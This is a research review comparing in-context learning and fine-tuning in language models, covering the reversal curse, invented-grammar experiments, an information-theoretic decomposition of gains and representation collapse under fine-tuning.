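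Augmentation doesn't teach the model to make such inferences for itself. Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of invented categories but augmented only one. On the other set, the augmented model did no better than one with ordinary fine-tuning. They think the model improved on reversals in the augmented set because the added text contained the test questions. Augmentation closes the gap by bringing the test into distribution, as adding HANS or PAWS examples to the training data does.

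### Why the trained wording matters

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that the reversal curse is one case of a wider problem. Suppose a training document contains "Plato taught Aristotle", and the task is to answer "Who did Plato teach?" The weight updates improve the model's answers to that question and similar ones, but they generally don't prepare it for "Who taught Aristotle?", even if other examples have taught it how to answer questions of that form. If the sentence is in the prompt, the model can relate it to whichever question is asked, so nobody has to anticipate the question during training.

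A system that retrieves relevant training documents and places them in the prompt generalised better on many tests of this kind. The retrieval was perfect by design, so the results are an upper bound on what retrieval could add.

Chaudhry and colleagues tried to get the same benefit without documents in the prompt. They used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to write out what it remembers before answering. This came close to ICL on syllogisms and also worked on categories held out of the reinforcement learning. It stayed well below ICL on pure reversals, where no chain of other facts leads to the answer.

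For one of those reversals, the model had to identify the free-diver who swam with the Kraken. In its written reasoning, it named more than a dozen celebrities, recalled each one's description and ruled each one out. The facts were in its weights, but it could recall them only from the name, so it had to search through names.

Models can sometimes recall a fact in forms other than the one they were trained on. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that models trained identically on the same facts can differ in later recall, depending on which forms of request they were trained on beforehand. Even a little of this earlier training improved recall of facts that the model had never seen in those forms. Berglund and colleagues gave their models similar training by including extra facts in both orders, but it didn't help, so reversal may be harder to teach than other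 changes of form.

### Is this an open-book exam against a closed-book one?

Ghosh and colleagues compare ICL to an open-book exam and fine-tuning to a closed-book one. Their comparison also suggests an objection to the DeepMind experiments. The prompted Gemini has the documents in its prompt when it answers, while the fine-tuned Gemini has to rely on memory, so the difference in scores might measure memory rather than generalisation.

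Forgetting alone can't explain the results. A model that had forgotten the facts would also fail on questions in the trained order, but GPT-3 answered 96.7% of one set of those correctly. Augmented fine-tuning is also closed-book, and it matched or beat ICL. So the fine-tuned model often has the fact but can't use it to answer the question, which is a failure to generalise.

The objection does limit how far the result generalises. Each HANS or PAWS test item contains all the information needed to answer it, and the examples only teach the model what to do with that information. Since neither method has to retrieve stored facts, an advantage in using them is no reason to expect an advantage on shortcut tests, and Mosbach and colleagues didn't find one in OPT.

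### Rules and exemplars

An older experiment seems to point the other way. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, asked whether a model generalises by a simple rule or by similarity to the examples it has seen. If red squares and red circles are both "blick" and blue circles are "toma", a rule-based learner calls a blue square "toma", because colour alone explains all the examples. An exemplar-based learner is equally likely to choose either label, because the blue square shares its shape with a blick and its colour with a toma.

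Small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data gave the rule-based answer every time when using knowledge in their weights, but only half the time when using knowledge in the prompt. A language model with 70 billion weights was partly rule-based in context, the 7-billion version was less so, and the 1-billion version was purely exemplar-based. Chan and colleagues think that large-scale training on language, which is full of rules, creates the tendency to follow rules in context. A small transformer also became rule-based in context when its pretraining required rules. Chan and colleagues did not test how pretrained language models generalise from knowledge in their weights.

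The preference for examples over rules when learning from a prompt fades with model size and language pretraining, which may be why fine-tuning, which favours rules, did not win overall on Lampinen and colleagues' tests. This also fits the syllogism results, where in-context learning fell behind fine-tuning in Flash-8B but not in the larger Flash. The tasks also differ. A rule that sorts objects by colour is simple because it can ignore shape, but answering a question about Aristotle after learning about Plato requires details that the trained task did not need.

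Nor is the simplest rule always the right one, as the word-overlap shortcut in MNLI shows.

### Invented grammars

Ghosh and colleagues removed meaning from the task altogether. Their main language consists of strings of digits, generated by rules that expand symbols over several levels. For example, at the lowest level, one symbol becomes 3 1 or 1 2 3 with equal probability, and another becomes 6 5 or 6 4 5. A model receives only valid strings, without instructions, as fine-tuning data or as a prompt.

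To test it, they turn copies of new valid strings into near misses by adding, deleting or replacing a single digit. The score, AUC, is the chance that a random valid string gets a lower loss than a random near miss. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. They don't compare the losses directly because a prompt can change the probability of every string, valid or not.

They tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning each for up to 50 epochs and using the best epoch for testing. The table gives averages by model family. Model families can be compared within each method, but the methods can't be compared with each other because the columns cover different numbers of strings.

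| Family | Fine-tuned, 1 to 1,024 strings | Prompted, up to 32 strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| OPT | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

Every model reached at least 0.99 when fine-tuned on enough strings, such as 512. With equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning beat ICL in most models, and ICL came close in only a few, such as Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

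ICL also depended on which symbols the grammar used. When Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that barely occur in pretraining text, ICL in Qwen-2.5-7B performed worst, while fine-tuning was much less affected. Nonsense names had similarly hurt Gemini's ICL.

The OOD test used new languages, made by changing between one and five rules of the grammar, and the models received no further training. Fine-tuning no longer had an advantage over in-context learning. Both methods did well on the language closest to the original and poorly on the rest.

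This tie is weak evidence about generalisation. The first change to the grammar replaces 1 2 3 with 1 3 2. Every string contains five or eight of the affected symbols, and each symbol has an even chance of using the changed expansion, so about 98% of the strings in even the nearest language break the original rules. Nothing in the training strings suggests that 1 3 2 is allowed, so even a model that had learned the original grammar perfectly could not work out the new one. It could succeed only by relying on the rules that stayed the same. Ghosh and colleagues recommend ICL for unfamiliar languages because it leaves the model's general abilities intact, but it did no better than fine-tuning in their own test.

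### Their case against earlier comparisons

Ghosh and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagree because many were unfair. Some compared models of different sizes or gave the methods different numbers of examples. Several comparisons between GPT-3 and BERT-style models have both problems.

Two of their other criticisms are less convincing. The first is that Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned too little, because their models made only two to five passes over the data. But SQuAD has tens of thousands of training questions, so two passes over it amount to far more training than 50 passes over 16 examples.

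Ghosh and colleagues also criticise Mosbach and colleagues for using a measure that isn't comparable between methods. But Mosbach and colleagues measured accuracy, which depends only on which permitted answer is most probable for a given item. Ghosh and colleagues' own MNLI test is similar, since it checks whether the right label has a lower loss than a wrong one.

In that test, they taught models with MNLI pairs and tested them on the same genre or a different one. As the number of examples grew, fine-tuning beat ICL on both. They conclude that natural-language benchmarks can't cleanly separate in-distribution from OOD tasks. A simpler explanation is that a change of genre is a mild shift, since it hardly affected ESIM either.

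Qwen-2.5-7B did much better on MNLI than the other models. Ghosh and colleagues suspect contamination because MNLI is older than the model, but it is older than all 18 models, so its age can't explain why one of them stands out. Searches of public pretraining corpora have found little of MNLI, but nobody outside Alibaba can search Qwen's.

### Why the two studies differ

The most important difference is that every correct answer in Lampinen and colleagues' tests of factual knowledge follows from the training documents, whereas the changed grammars don't follow from the training strings. Reasoning about the training data can therefore help a model on the factual tests, but it can't reveal the changed grammars.

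The DeepMind tests also use familiar kinds of inference, although the facts are invented. Ordinary text often restates facts in reverse and draws conclusions from general statements. Inventing the words removes contamination, but the pretraining data still covers the type of problem. By contrast, few documents require a reader to work out a hidden grammar from strings of digits. The results therefore fit the idea that prompting has its largest advantage where pretraining has taught the necessary skill.

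Model size probably contributes, since ICL lost part of its advantage in the smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Ghosh and colleagues tested nothing above 13 billion parameters. But size isn't a reliable guide, because Mistral-7B was better at ICL than the 12-billion-parameter version. Testing Gemini on the grammars and the smaller models on the invented facts would show how much of the difference is due to the task and how much to the model, but neither team did this.

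### When each method should win

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, offer a general way to compare the methods, by counting the bits that each saves on new questions. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 1/8, encoding that answer takes 3 bits. If adaptation raises the probability to 1/2, encoding takes 1 bit and the gain is 2 bits. They prove that the average gain always splits into three parts:

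gain = bits stored + prior repair − decoding loss

The bits stored are the information that the prompt or the new weights contain about the answer. Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, such as which labels are possible. Examples can provide this benefit even when they contain no information about the answer, which is how Chlon and Huang explain why demonstrations with random labels help. Decoding loss is the shortfall when the model's predictions don't fully use the information in the prompt or weights.

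A prompt can store only what its context window holds, and fine-tuning can store only what the trainable weights have room for. When examples and questions come from the same task, three results follow:

- Fine-tuning must win if its gain exceeds the information in the examples that fit in the window, plus prior repair. This can happen only when there is more data than the window holds.
- ICL must win if its gain exceeds what the trainable weights can store, plus prior repair. This applies to very small adapters.
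- If all the data fits in the window, fine-tuning can lead by at most ICL's decoding loss.

They checked this on a small transformer pretrained for regression, where they could calculate the information exactly. With a window of 8 examples, fine-tuning overtook ICL once there were 128 examples to learn from, and with a window of 16 it did so at 256. When all the examples fitted in the window, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the model worse, and ICL did better by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per question. On Shakespeare passages short enough for GPT-2's window, fine-tuning still did better by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, so GPT-2 must have failed to use at least that much of the information in its prompt.

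The context window matters for PaLM's results on CFQ, since a prompt held only a tiny fraction of the training set. The reversal curse looks like decoding loss. The model can produce the link between name and description in one direction, so the fine-tuned weights contain it, but the model's predictions in the other direction don't use it. Augmentation adds no new facts, so it must work mainly by reducing that loss.

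Ghosh and colleagues' 32 strings fit in every model's context window, but the models still performed very differently under ICL. That suggests large decoding losses in the weaker models, though AUC doesn't measure loss in bits. The size of the decoding loss on a shifted test usually decides whether a method generalises, and the theory can't predict it.

### What changes inside the model

In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between the two methods when their accuracy is the same. In their task, a hidden straight line divides pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 into those labelled "Baz" and those labelled "Rud". They gave Llama-3-8B the same examples in the same order with both methods, up to 200 per label, and then tested it on all 10,000 possible pairs.

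The two methods learned at similar speeds and reached similar accuracy, but their errors differed. ICL did best when the line was horizontal, vertical or diagonal. With lines at other angles, it drew the boundary too close to the diagonal, as if the task were to say which number is larger. Fine-tuning also did better at those three angles, but its bias towards the diagonal was weaker. The Bayesian account of ICL would predict this, because comparing two numbers is a familiar task, unlike classifying points by an arbitrary sloping line.

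Prompting was also sensitive to the order of the examples. When the labels strictly alternated, the model continued the pattern and gave every test pair the same label, even pairs that appeared in the prompt with the other label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B couldn't learn a linear rule on the internal vectors of random tokens. The same model can learn a linear rule on ordinary numbers, so it probably failed because the kind of rule was unfamiliar rather than because the model is weak. However, the problem with ordinary numbers was also much easier, with only two numbers and two labels.

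Fine-tuning made the middle layers' activations collapse into two opposite clusters, one for each label, whereas with ICL, different inputs kept distinct representations throughout the network. Neither LoRA nor freezing the output layer prevented the collapse, though LoRA reduced it. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, feature distortion comes from a new, untrained head, but these models had no new head, so fine-tuning can reshape a model's features without one.

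A model that keeps only the label has little information left to answer other questions about the input, which would fit the weak results on reversed facts. But the evidence is only a correlation, because Confavreux and colleagues didn't prevent the collapse and check whether generalisation improved. Their test pairs also came from the same range of numbers as the examples.
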